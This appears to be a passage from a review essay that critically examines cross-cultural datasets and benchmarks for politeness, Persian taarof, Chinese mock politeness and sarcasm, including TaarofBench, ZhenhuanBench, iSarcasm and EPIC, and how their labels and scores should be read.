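The raters also scored some of the original English requests, which US residents had already rated. They agreed with one another less in English (0.36) than in their own language (0.46). Srinivasan and Choi write that this held in all nine languages, but their own figures show the reverse for Tamil. They suggest that people judge politeness less precisely in a foreign language. This is plausible, so disagreement with American raters needn't come from different values.

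These raters' scores had correlations of 0.21 to 0.29 with those of individual American raters. Correlations with the average of the five Americans' scores, which is less noisy, ranged from 0.40 for Spanish speakers to 0.52 for French speakers. The correlation was higher for Tamil speakers, at 0.49, than for Spanish speakers, so speakers of European languages didn't always agree more with the Americans.

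On average, two raters who shared a first language agreed more closely on the English requests (0.36) than a rater from abroad agreed with an American (0.25). The gap could reflect culture, but the instructions also differed. The new raters knew they were reading messages between Wikipedia editors, whereas the Americans had imagined an email from a co-worker. Correcting for noise as Wong and colleagues did would also require knowing how closely the Americans agreed with one another on the same requests.

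### How the design may favour agreement

The 81% accuracy on TyDiP is hard to interpret as a measure of universality, partly because the test uses only the most polite and least polite quarters of the requests. If the model did no better than chance on the omitted half, its accuracy on all the requests would be about 65% in the nine languages and 70% in English. The selection would hide most cultural differences over mildly polite or mildly rude requests. It doesn't hide every difference, though, because Srinivasan and Choi chose the extremes by native speakers' scores. A request that Koreans found very rude would stay in the test even if Americans would have found it polite.

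The other is how they chose the raters. Fifteen candidates per language took a qualifying test, in which they translated five requests into English and scored them for politeness. A model trained on the American labels had confidently rated these requests as very polite or very impolite. Srinivasan and Choi removed candidates whose scores were far from the model's, or whose translations were so close to Google Translate's that they might have been copied. This left 7 to 11 candidates per language, or 89 of 135 in total.

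This filter may have made the labels more American, though the study did not measure this. Raters who consistently disagreed with the American-trained model on the qualifying requests were likely to be excluded, and the remaining raters' labels were then used to test a model with the same training. The filter may also have raised agreement in the raters' own languages compared with English, because all the qualifying requests were in those languages.

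As a precaution, Srinivasan and Choi used only confident predictions. Researchers who knew four of the languages checked the predictions in those languages, found them mostly correct, and also monitored the filtering of workers. The other five languages had no such check. Careless workers are a real problem on crowdsourcing platforms, and most of the people removed may have been careless or relying on machine translation. The filtering probably raised the 81% figure, but by an unknown amount.

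All the raters also had to know English, because Srinivasan and Choi wrote one set of guidelines for everyone. Under these guidelines, a request was less polite if it assumed the other editor had broken the rules on purpose, and its style was not very polite if the rater could think of a more polite way to say it. Bilingual raters applying an English definition may judge politeness more like Americans than other speakers of their language would.

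### Four languages beyond requests

Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023) built the Holistic Politeness Dataset for *Comparing Styles across Languages*. It covers English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese and avoids several of these restrictions. They collected 22,800 snippets, 5,700 per language, from Wikipedia discussions of articles that exist in all four languages. Three native speakers rated each snippet from "rude" to "polite". Havaldar and colleagues included every type of sentence, such as statements and thanks, kept the middle of the scale, and didn't force each rater's average to zero. To catch careless raters, they used simple attention checks in the raters' own language, which didn't require anyone to agree with a model.

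With the disputed cases included, chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the Stanford corpus when converted to the same scale. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average snippet scored 0.33 in Japanese, −0.12 in Chinese, and close to zero in English and Spanish. Japanese editors may write more politely, or Japanese raters may be more generous. TyDiP's rescaling would have removed this difference.

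Havaldar and colleagues trained a separate model on each language's ratings to find out which words and sentence types mattered. They then used Shapley values to divide each model's predicted score for a text among its words, and averaged the results by category.

| Marker | English | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks and apologies | polite | polite | polite | polite |
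| "What", "why" and similar questions | rude | rude | rude | rude |
| "Please" | not polite | not polite | strongly polite | not polite |
| "By the way" | polite | rude | polite | rude |
| Compliments ("great", "interesting") | polite | polite | polite | slightly rude |
| Yes/no questions | polite | mildly rude | mildly rude | rude |

Familiar terms such as "bro" and "mate" also had opposite effects, lowering predicted politeness in English and Chinese but raising it in Japanese. Some markers work the same way in all four languages while others reverse, and the reversals don't separate East from West. For example, "by the way" has the same effect in English and Japanese, and the opposite effect in Spanish and Chinese.

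The results for "please" show how easily a difference between datasets can be mistaken for a difference between cultures. In the Stanford corpus, "please" inside a sentence went with high politeness scores, but Havaldar and colleagues found that it doesn't signal politeness even in English. They also found no clear difference between "could you" and "can you". Both studies used messages from the English Wikipedia, and Havaldar and colleagues describe their English raters as American.

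The choice of texts and the analysis both changed. The newer dataset includes rebukes such as "This has been debated to death; please read the archives", which raters found quite rude. Its Shapley values estimate what a word contributes alongside the others, whereas the Stanford figures are averages for whole requests. The Spanish result has more support, because Srinivasan and Choi also found that "please" was associated with politeness in every language except Spanish.

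Some of the other reversals may come from the method. The models' predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.65, accounting for just over 40% of the variation. Havaldar and colleagues got similar signs from other models, but those relied on the same word lists. Havaldar and colleagues made the Japanese list from a Chinese one by machine translation and an automatic search for related words, and no native speakers cleaned it up. Japanese speakers may therefore not use the listed equivalents of "bro" the way English speakers use "bro". To identify yes/no questions, the researchers translated everything into English and applied an English classifier.

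They also acknowledge that politeness probably differs between Spain and Mexico, and that Wikipedia discussions resemble workplace communication more than talk among friends. These limits also apply to later work that reuses the data. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) uses the word categories as expert knowledge for judging explanations of models, and *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) uses the dataset to study style that gets lost in translation.

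### American tweets and Chinese microblogs

In *Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020), Li, Hickman and colleagues looked at everyday posts instead of messages about work. They sampled 5,300 posts each from US Twitter and Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, all written in 2014. Two native speakers rated each post. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53 for Twitter and 0.66 for Weibo, much higher than in the Holistic Politeness Dataset.

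Part of the reason may be that one of the researchers met the raters beforehand and went through the Stanford study's list of politeness strategies, with definitions and examples. This made the raters more likely to apply the same standard, which came from research on American ratings of English requests. Similarities between the two groups are therefore weaker evidence of universality, and any remaining differences are more striking.

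Most of the differences were in how strongly language features were associated with politeness or impoliteness. Expressions of gratitude correlated with politeness almost three times as strongly on Weibo as on Twitter, and informal language and words about death were more closely associated with impoliteness on Weibo. In both languages, "please" at the start of a sentence was less polite than "please" in general, as in the Stanford corpus.

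The word "you" was generally associated with impoliteness on Weibo, but not on Twitter. The exception on Weibo was the respectful form *nín*, which was associated with politeness. Li and colleagues point out that Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, so saying "you" can sound like an accusation. The difference may therefore have more to do with grammar than with how much Chinese and American readers value politeness.

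The researchers attribute several other differences to China's collectivism or stricter social norms. Their data can't establish this, because country, language, website and raters all changed together. With only two raters per post, a personal dislike of slang could also be mistaken for a national one. Ratings of isolated posts miss some conventions, such as Persian taarof, in which people make polite offers they don't mean literally.

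The two studies that include Mandarin also reached different results for it. Li and colleagues found that words expressing group membership were associated with politeness, more strongly on Weibo than on Twitter, whereas Havaldar and colleagues found that familiar terms of address were rude in Chinese Wikipedia discussions. The word categories are not identical, and addressing "friends" in a public post is a different social act from calling another editor "mate" in an argument. Native speakers of Mandarin rated the texts in both studies, so a change of setting may be enough to make a polite marker rude, even within one culture.

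## Politeness that is not meant literally: Persian taarof and Chinese mock politeness

In the studies so far, raters judged how polite a message sounded. But a person can sound polite and still say the wrong thing. At the end of a ride in Iran, for example, the taxi driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A foreign passenger might answer, "That's very kind, thank you so much!" and leave without paying. Iranians would recognise the offer as taarof, a system of ritual politeness, and insist on paying.

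Taarof consists largely of offers and refusals that neither side takes literally. A guest turns down food two or three times before accepting it, people play down compliments, and two people at a door each try to let the other go first. How much taarof is appropriate depends on rank and closeness. Iranians learn it through years of practice and correction rather than from explicit rules, so it is hard to write an answer key for it.

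### An answer key drawn from the literature

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a benchmark of 450 role-play scenarios in English. The researchers took 30 kinds of taarof from 15 sources, including journal articles, the Cultural Atlas website and theses from universities in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Each scenario gives a place, two roles, an opening line and usually some background, and the researchers attached the kind of response that custom requires. In one, the model plays an employee whose boss gets up to pour some coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first.

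In 30% of the scenarios, taarof would be a mistake. In one, the model plays a CEO whose employee has brought a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some. Declining could seem disrespectful. Without such cases, a model could score very well by refusing everything.

Sadr and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios by hand, according to the paper's appendix (the main text says 100). GPT-4 then produced two variants of each, changing details such as the place and the roles. Five native Persian speakers with backgrounds in language technology, linguistics and the social sciences reviewed all 450 scenarios. The gold labels therefore come from published descriptions of taarof and checks by a few specialists. A vote among ordinary Iranians would have shown how many agree with each answer.

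The model receives everything except the expected response and writes the next line of the conversation. GPT-4 then compares this line with the expected response and decides whether it fits. On 50 replies that the researchers also labelled by hand, GPT-4 agreed with their labels 94% of the time. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 84% and 98%. This comparison requires little knowledge of taarof because GPT-4 is given the expected response, but any error in that response will carry over into GPT-4's decision.

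### Who gets taarof right

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small open model Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people. One group was heritage speakers, who typically grew up abroad in Persian-speaking families.

| Group | Taarof appropriate | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
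| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Eleven people is a small group, so each human figure could be several points off, but chance is very unlikely to explain a 40-point gap between native speakers and non-Iranians. The models do about as well as the non-Iranians. The right-hand column is a weaker test of knowledge of the custom, because someone who has never heard of taarof and accepts what is offered will often answer correctly there.

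Native speakers departed from the answer key on 18% of the scenarios that called for taarof. Some of these answers may be slips, but others may reflect real differences among Iranians, since close friends use less taarof and a scenario may not say how close two friends are. A fair target for a model is therefore nearer 82% than 100%.

Some non-Iranians were sure of their answers and had reasons for them. In one scenario, a guest has already declined chocolate several times, and the host insists, "I won't take no for an answer." One participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!" The correct answer in the key is to accept out of respect.

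Sadr and colleagues describe the models' bias as Western-style directness, while Zhao and Hawkins found that models hedge more than people do. These findings are compatible because the two studies measure different things. A model can phrase its reply softly and indirectly and still accept the free taxi ride.

### The same scenarios in Persian

Translating the prompts into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score on scenarios that call for taarof from 36.6% to 68.6%. Scores rose by 33 points for GPT-4o, 25 for Claude, 13 for Llama 3 and 11 for Dorna. The custom and the expected responses were the same in both languages, so the low English scores can't be due only to missing knowledge. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof but seldom applied it in English, even though every prompt set the scene in Iran. Deleting the words "in Iran" hardly changed their scores. *TARAZ*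 (2026), a short-answer test on Persian culture, cites the gains from Persian prompts to argue against evaluating models only in English.

Dorna had extra training on Persian but scored 40.7% on the English prompts, about the same as Llama 3, so such training alone may not be enough to improve how a model handles taarof.

The researchers also made 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in a character's gender. The expected response is the same for men and women, but all five models scored higher when replying to a woman. GPT-4o scored 43.6% with women and 30.9% with men. In one restaurant scene it insisted on paying, as custom requires, but gave the wrong reason, saying that in "our culture" the man covers the meal.

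### What the politeness classifier missed

Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Intel's *Polite Guard*, an open-source classifier that labels text as polite, somewhat polite, neutral or impolite. It put 84.5% of the replies in the top two classes, while only 41.7% met Persian expectations. The paper's wording suggests that the second figure is a share of the polite replies alone. But they also subtract one figure from the other to get a gap of 42.8 points, which makes sense only if both are shares of all the replies.

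Roughly half of Llama 3's replies sounded polite but broke the custom, whichever way the 41.7% is read. If it is a share of the polite replies, 49% of all replies were polite but inappropriate. If it is a share of all replies, the proportion is between 43% and 58%. Examples include accepting a colleague's lunch at once and thanking someone for a compliment without playing it down.

This is good evidence that polite wording and appropriate behaviour are separate constructs, so a high score for the first doesn't guarantee the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, similarly says that doing well on "a Western politeness rubric" is not the same as behaving appropriately everywhere.

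But the gap doesn't measure a difference between Western and Iranian judgements. *Polite Guard* is a small model that Intel trained on synthetic customer-service exchanges, and Intel doesn't guarantee its accuracy beyond customer reviews, product reviews and corporate communications. Its "polite" label covers text that is considerate and respectful, often with courteous phrases and a friendly tone. *Polite Guard* classifies tone, whereas TaarofBench scores whether a reply does the right thing in the situation. Even within a single culture, a reply could have a polite tone and still be wrong for the situation.

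The classifier is not a reliable stand-in for American raters either. The paper's examples of polite but inappropriate replies include one that tells a friend her sandwich is "a bit too plain for my taste", which many Americans would find rude.

It would help to know how the classifier rates the native speakers' own replies. If it passes them as often as it passed Llama 3's, it only fails to detect taarof. The problem would be worse if it passed them less often, because a benchmark based on it would then penalise Persian manners. The study of 33 people is the stronger evidence for a cultural difference, because all three groups answered the same scenarios.

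### Training the gap away

Llama 3 improved quickly with training. The researchers trained it on 532 examples from 345 scenarios and tested it on the other 105 scenarios, keeping variants of the same situation in the same set. The first row below shows the model before training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good replies, while direct preference optimisation also shows it a bad reply to avoid.

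| Method | Taarof appropriate | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The best result is close to the native speakers' 81.8%, though they answered a different selection of scenarios. Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt, without any training, gave 57.6%. The scores in the right-hand column didn't fall, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. But that column covers only 27 scenarios, so a rise from 63.0% to 70.4% means two more correct answers.

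A few hundred examples were enough to close most of the gap as TaarofBench measures it. It is less certain that the replies would seem natural to an Iranian, because GPT-4 both wrote some of the training examples and judged the results, and the answer key follows the same few rules, such as declining first or insisting on paying. At a cinema popcorn stand, the trained model insisted on paying because "You're a guest in our home," and the judge accepted this. The preference-trained model also did better on the new scenarios than on those it had trained on (68.4%), which suggests that the test set was easier for it or that the result was partly due to chance.

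### One custom, one reply and older models

TaarofBench gives one expected response for the whole of Iran. Sadr and colleagues acknowledge that it captures the norms at one moment, and those norms change. In cities, for instance, many shopkeepers now name their price after a single ritual refusal. The model also writes only one line, although real taarof can take several rounds, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an employee who first refuses the boss's coffee would eventually accept it.

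*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises the benchmark as too narrow to assess how well a model fits a culture in general. This is a fair objection if the benchmark is used to test "Persian culture", but one custom is enough to show that a politeness rating can miss something important.

The five models date from 2024, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still relied on the 2025 results in October 2026. Current models may do much better, especially since the older ones had learned more than their English scores suggested.

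*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026), a later study, gives some related evidence, though only for small models. It tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 81 customs and superstitions, including taarof. The researchers wrote the questions from their own experience of Iranian society. For each custom, they described one person who follows it and one who breaks it, and asked whether each behaviour was appropriate.

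Most of the models approved of most behaviours, correct or not. Gemma 3 accepted 92% of the correct behaviours but rejected only 31% of the violations. Some models approved of both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort. Persian training made this worse for Llama 3.1. Its Persian version, Dorna2, accepted 91% of correct behaviours, up from 63%, but rejected only 30% of violations, down from 73%. The average of the two figures fell from 68% to about 60%, although a test with only correct behaviours would have shown a large improvement.

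### When the polite words are an attack

Mock politeness uses polite words to insult someone, whereas the polite words in taarof mean less than they seem to. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZhenhuanBench, a test of mock politeness built from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about rivalry among an emperor's consorts. In one scene, a consort congratulates a newly pregnant rival: "Sister Fucha is truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days." Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited Fucha, so the remark hints that he may not be the father. The Empress understands the hint and cannot smile, but another consort takes the remark as praise.

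The benchmark has 1,592 items of four kinds. The model picks the speaker's real intention from four options, picks what a particular listener privately concludes, describes every listener's reaction in its own words, or classifies a line as genuinely polite, mock polite or openly impolite.

All the gold labels come from one person, a popular commentator on the Chinese video site Bilibili who has analysed the drama line by line. Kang and colleagues transcribed 47 hours of the commentary, and a language model turned it into notes on 1,506 lines. An automated check flagged 19% of these notes, often because they summarised the plot instead of stating an intention, and repaired most of them. For 66% of the items, the researchers also found a second source with the same reading, nearly always an English-language podcast about the series and in only 28 cases the original novel.

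No panel of annotators judged the scenes, so there is no agreement figure, and Kang and colleagues report no human scores. Other Chinese viewers might agree with a model's answer that was marked wrong. Using a scripted drama reduces this risk somewhat, because later episodes can reveal what a character intended, which real conversations seldom do.

These are the scores on the 791 public items. The last row shows the second-to-last model after training on the commentary.

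| Model | Speaker's intention | One listener's conclusion | Reactions in free text | Type of politeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2% | 79.6% | 58.4% | 89.6% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5% | 78.8% | 53.3% | 89.6% | 72.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.4% | 67.9% | 53.4% | 77.4% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.2% | 58.8% | 49.4% | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 50.4% | 39.0% | 63.2% | 49.3% |
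| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 34.2% | 26.9% | 32.1% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 66.1% | 67.5% | 27.4% | 67.9% | 56.7% |

The two leading models are American, as on the Chinese test NICE. Both classify the type of politeness correctly about nine times in ten, but this task includes only lines that the commentary placed clearly in one class. Predicting who in the room has understood the insult is harder. Another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, graded the free-text answers. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked the models in almost the same order but gave somewhat different scores, including 61.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

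Some of these scores may come from familiarity with a famous series. When Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names in 508 questions, Qwen3.8-Max's score fell from 67.9% to 58.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 61.8% to 58.3%. They didn't run this check on GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Definitions and training

An earlier Chinese test had suggested that explaining mock politeness to a model helps. In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) gave six models 100 dialogues, some from television and interviews and the rest written by language models. Adding a definition to the prompt raised ByteDance's Doubao from 86% to 91%, but it helped only three of the six models, and GPT-5.1 fell from 81% to 78%. With 100 items, most of these changes could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese models do better than American ones, but that difference could also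 be due to chance. Without the definition, DeepSeek scored 86% and GPT-5.1 81%, but Alibaba's Qwen-Max, also Chinese, scored only 72%.

Kang and colleagues gave three models a definition, and all three scored 5 to 16 points lower on ZhenhuanBench. One possible reason is that, under their definition, listeners usually understand the attack, whereas some items depend on a listener missing it. A short extract from the commentary raised Gemma 4's score from 65.7% to 85.2%, but the answer key comes from the same commentary, so the gain is weak evidence of what the model lacked.

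Training on the commentary raised Qwen3-8B's score on the multiple-choice questions from 36.8% to 67.0%, about level with Kimi K2.6, which was much stronger than Qwen3-8B before the training. Renaming the characters didn't lower Qwen3-8B's score, so it had learned more than facts about particular people. But it barely improved at describing listeners' reactions in its own words, from 26.9% to 27.4%. Gains on tests from other sources were modest. For example, its score for telling sarcastic English texts from plain rewordings rose from 82% to 86%.

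### What a rating of the wording would miss

In the Stanford corpus, requests with compliments scored among the most polite. A model that had learned this pattern would probably rate both the remark to Fucha and the foreign passenger's thanks as polite. The first rating would count as a mistake on ZhenhuanBench, where the correct answer depends on what the speaker and her listeners know, and the second would count as a mistake on TaarofBench, where it depends on what the passenger ought to do next.

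These mistakes have different causes. A passenger has to know an Iranian custom to answer the taxi driver properly, whereas a viewer mainly has to know how often the Emperor visits Fucha to understand the remark about her. Mock politeness is also familiar outside China. In one of Zhang and colleagues' dialogues, a man arrives late at a barbecue and a friend remarks that the restaurant should feel honoured by a visit from someone so busy. An English speaker can recognise the sarcasm without knowing anything about China.

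A low score on ZhenhuanBench may therefore reflect general trouble with indirect meaning as much as ignorance of Chinese norms. Researchers could separate the two by giving the scenes to Chinese viewers and, in translation, to readers elsewhere, much as Sadr and colleagues did with their three groups.

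## Irony and sarcasm: raters from different countries reading the same posts

Irony, like mock politeness, requires readers to notice that the writer means something other than the literal meaning of the words. Sarcasm is irony that mocks or criticises, though researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. Most of the politeness studies gave different texts to different groups of raters, but several studies of irony and sarcasm showed the same texts to people from different countries.

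### How the standard English tests got their labels

SocKET tests irony and sarcasm with Reddit comments and tweets. The comments come from SARC, a large collection that the commenters in effect labelled themselves. Reddit users sometimes mark sarcasm by ending a comment with "/s", and comments with this tag count as sarcastic in SARC. The tweets appear to come from SemEval-2018, a competition whose organisers collected 4,792 tweets, half of them ironic. They searched for the hashtags #irony, #sarcasm and #not, removed the hashtags, and had annotators label the tweets by hand. According to *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (2022), the annotators used four categories: irony that says something positive to mean something negative or the reverse, other verbal irony, ironic situations, and no irony.

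Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, distinguish intended sarcasm, which a writer can mark with a hashtag, from perceived sarcasm, which annotators label. They found a large gap between the two in an older set of tweets, whose creators had searched for sarcasm hashtags, removed them and asked annotators to judge the text alone. Of the 831 tweets that originally had such a hashtag, the annotators labelled 486 (58%) not sarcastic. Some of those writers may not have meant to be sarcastic, because people also use the hashtag to talk about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!" Others may have added it because their sarcasm was hard to recognise without it.

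### What authors meant and what readers saw

For their own dataset, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets that they had already posted. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and reworded it to say literally what they meant. After a linguist removed unclear cases, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets remained. Of the contributors, 56% were from the UK and 41% from the US.

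Three Prolific workers judged each tweet in a test set, and the majority vote became its label. Oprea and Magdy chose workers of the same gender and from the same country to keep cultural differences out of the labels.

| | Raters: sarcastic | Raters: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The raters missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic weren't meant that way. Kappa between the authors and the majority vote works out at 0.51, and between individual raters it was 0.36 to 0.39. So people often disagree about sarcasm even when the raters all come from one country. (Some of the misreadings here may be national too, since the authors came from both Britain and America.)

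*The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (Oprea and Magdy, 2020) later compared British and American readers directly. It is unclear whether the study found an effect of country. The abstract lists age, country and being a native English speaker as significant influences, but the introduction lists gender instead of country. Age still mattered when readers could also see the surrounding tweets and the author's profile, but the introduction reports that gender and native language mattered less.

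Models did much worse on iSarcasm than on older datasets, with the best F-score falling from 0.87 to 0.36. The F-score combines the share of sarcastic texts a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Oprea and Magdy suspect that the older datasets contain mainly obvious sarcasm. But F-scores also fall when sarcasm is rarer. A program that calls every text sarcastic gets 0.67 if half the texts are sarcastic, and 0.32 if 19% are, as in the table above.

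A version of SARC in which about 20% of the comments are sarcastic allows a fairer comparison. One model scored 0.79 on that version and 0.29 on iSarcasm, so the rarity of sarcasm can't explain the whole drop. SARC also has far more training examples, which may explain part of it. Still, a benchmark's scores can change a great deal when its makers replace readers' labels with authors' labels, even if no other culture is involved.

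### Two Indian linguists and American posts

Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, had two Indian raters relabel two datasets that Americans had labelled, one of 2,278 tweets and the other of 5,854 discussion forum posts. Both raters were women over 50 and professional linguists, each with more than 8,000 hours' experience of annotating English.

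The table shows kappa for each pair of raters or labels. Joshi and colleagues had no figure for agreement among the Americans on the forum posts.

| Comparison | Tweets | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with one another | 0.81 | – |
| The two Indian raters | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| First Indian rater and American label | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Second Indian rater and American label | 0.51 | 0.29 |

On the tweets, raters agreed clearly more within each nationality than across the two. Adjusting for noise within each nationality, as Wong and colleagues did for facial expressions, raises the cross-national figure to about 0.69. A figure of 1 would mean the two nationalities did not differ beyond noise. The 0.69 is approximate because each American label may combine several people's answers.

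The forum posts are harder to interpret. The two Indian raters agreed well with each other, yet one recognised 67% of the posts that the Americans had labelled sarcastic and the other only 41%. This gap may be purely personal. The American labels may also be noisy, since sarcasm in forum posts is hard to label. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) reports agreement of only 0.23 on sarcasm in such dialogues, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

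Many of the difficulties came from missing background knowledge. The Indian raters had to look up Terri Schiavo, whose life support was the subject of a legal dispute in the United States, and didn't know how Americans talk about gun-free zones. They were also unsure about a tweet that combined sunshine, work and "#yay", because a sunny day isn't necessarily pleasant in India. Another tweet made fun of footballers at the English club West Ham, whom many Americans wouldn't know either. A rater who knew the facts might well have agreed with the Americans, so these examples don't show that Indians have a different idea of sarcasm.

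Joshi and colleagues also trained a simple word-based classifier on each set of labels and tested it against the American labels. They measured the chance that it would rank a random sarcastic text above a random non-sarcastic one, where guessing would score 0.5. With Indian instead of American training labels, this chance fell from 0.82 to 0.77 on the tweets and from 0.73 to 0.67 on the forum posts.

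Neither drop was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the raters' difficulties did little harm. The test was too weak to establish this, because the classifiers had learned too little about sarcasm to show reliably whether the nationality of the labels matters. Accuracy on the tweets fell from 80.5% to 74.1%, but labelling every tweet "not sarcastic" would have scored 77.8%. On the forum posts, even the classifier trained on American labels did worse than labelling every post "not sarcastic" would have done.

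### Five countries and one set of conversations

*EPIC*, by Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, has many more raters and includes texts from each rater's own country. It contains 3,000 pairs of a post and a reply from Twitter and Reddit, 600 each from Australia, India, Ireland, the UK and the US. The 74 raters were recruited on Prolific, 14 from the US and 15 from each of the other countries. Each rater judged whether about 200 replies, drawn from all five countries, were ironic, and each reply got about five judgements.

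EPIC's Indian raters were Indian nationals living in other countries, because Prolific had no raters living in India. Years in Britain or elsewhere could have made their judgements more like those of the other raters. Any difference in EPIC between them and the other raters may therefore be smaller than it would be for people living in India.

At least one rater disagreed with the others on 67% of the pairs. Individual raters' agreement with the majority label averaged a kappa of 0.50 for the Irish and 0.41 for the Indians, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). Men and women had almost the same averages, 0.47 and 0.48. Raters who described themselves as Asian averaged 0.41 and white raters 0.49, a significant difference (p = 0.026). The 18 Asian raters probably include most of the 15 Indians, though, so the two results are not independent.

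Frenda and colleagues conclude that how people perceive irony depends on their cultural background, though the gap in the figures seems modest. Part of the gap could again come from unfamiliar references, because four-fifths of the texts were not from India.

The researchers then trained a separate BERT model on each group's labels. The table gives each model's F-scores for irony, measured against the majority label of all raters and against the labels of the group it was trained on.

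| Training labels from | Against the majority | Against the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Australians | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Indians | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Irish | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| British | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Americans | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Women | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Men | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Of the models trained on one country's labels, only the British one did better on its own country's labels than on everyone's. Among the age-group models, only the youngest group's did. If each country had its own clear idea of irony, a model trained on Indian labels, for example, should match Indian raters best. The likely reason most models didn't show this pattern is noise, since five raters from five countries judged a typical reply, and a "national" label was often one person's opinion.

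Frenda and colleagues instead emphasise that when a group's model labelled a reply ironic, it was usually correct more often by that group's labels than by the majority's. But 31% of individual ratings were "ironic", compared with only 23% of majority labels, excluding ties. A model's predictions of irony will tend to be correct more often where "ironic" labels are more common, even if the group has no shared perspective.

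Age seemed to matter more than country in these experiments. Any two national models gave the same answer for 88% to 97% of the test replies, with the Australian and Indian models among the closest pairs. Models for different generations agreed on 71% to 87% of the replies, or 79% to 87% without the oldest generation, which had only three raters.

### Nationality, age and gender in nine languages

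*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to 18,778 pairs in nine languages, with 506 raters. The English part is evidently EPIC again, with the same number of raters and one pair fewer. Studies that reuse it, such as *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), therefore depend on the same 74 people. The instructions defined irony as conveying the opposite of the literal meaning, so raters who use the word more broadly at home may have set aside their own definition.

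Casola and colleagues used a polarisation index to find out which characteristics divided the raters. Let agreement be 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the raters split evenly. The index for a reply is then

*P* = (average agreement within the groups) × (1 − agreement among all raters).

In one pair, a person writes "Curse Zeus for making me a mortal" and someone replies by cursing Zeus at greater length. Two men called the reply ironic and two women did not. Agreement is 1 within each gender and 0 across the evenly split panel, so *P* for gender is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

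Small groups often agree by chance, so the researchers also split the raters at random into groups of the same sizes and calculated how far the real index exceeded the random one. These are the results for the five languages with raters from known, different countries.

| Language | Countries | Gender | Age group | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 12% | 17% | 4% |
| Spanish | 5 | 7% | 12% | 4% |
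| German | 3 | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Portuguese | 2 | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| French | 2 | 14% | 12% | 20% |

The effects are small in absolute terms. In English, the index for age was 0.25, compared with 0.21 for random groups. Casola and colleagues name age and student status as the characteristics that divide raters most.

The low figures for nationality in English, Spanish and German are weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because the index can hardly detect its effect there. With about five raters spread over five countries, many national groups contain only one person and so can't show any internal disagreement. Shuffling the raters then leaves the index unchanged. In French and Portuguese, where about five raters came from just two countries, nationality had about as much effect as age, or more.

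Casola and colleagues also asked whether raters differ most from other raters when they read texts from their own country. For each text variety, they compared raters of one nationality with everyone else, using replies that most raters of that nationality had called ironic. Indian raters reading Indian texts had the highest index in English, at 0.50, and the researchers see similar connections for some other countries. But across all five languages, raters from the matching country had the highest index for only 6 of the 17 varieties, with a tie in a seventh. Chance would produce about five. The Indian result may be real, but the table as a whole doesn't show that raters generally differ most on texts from their own country.

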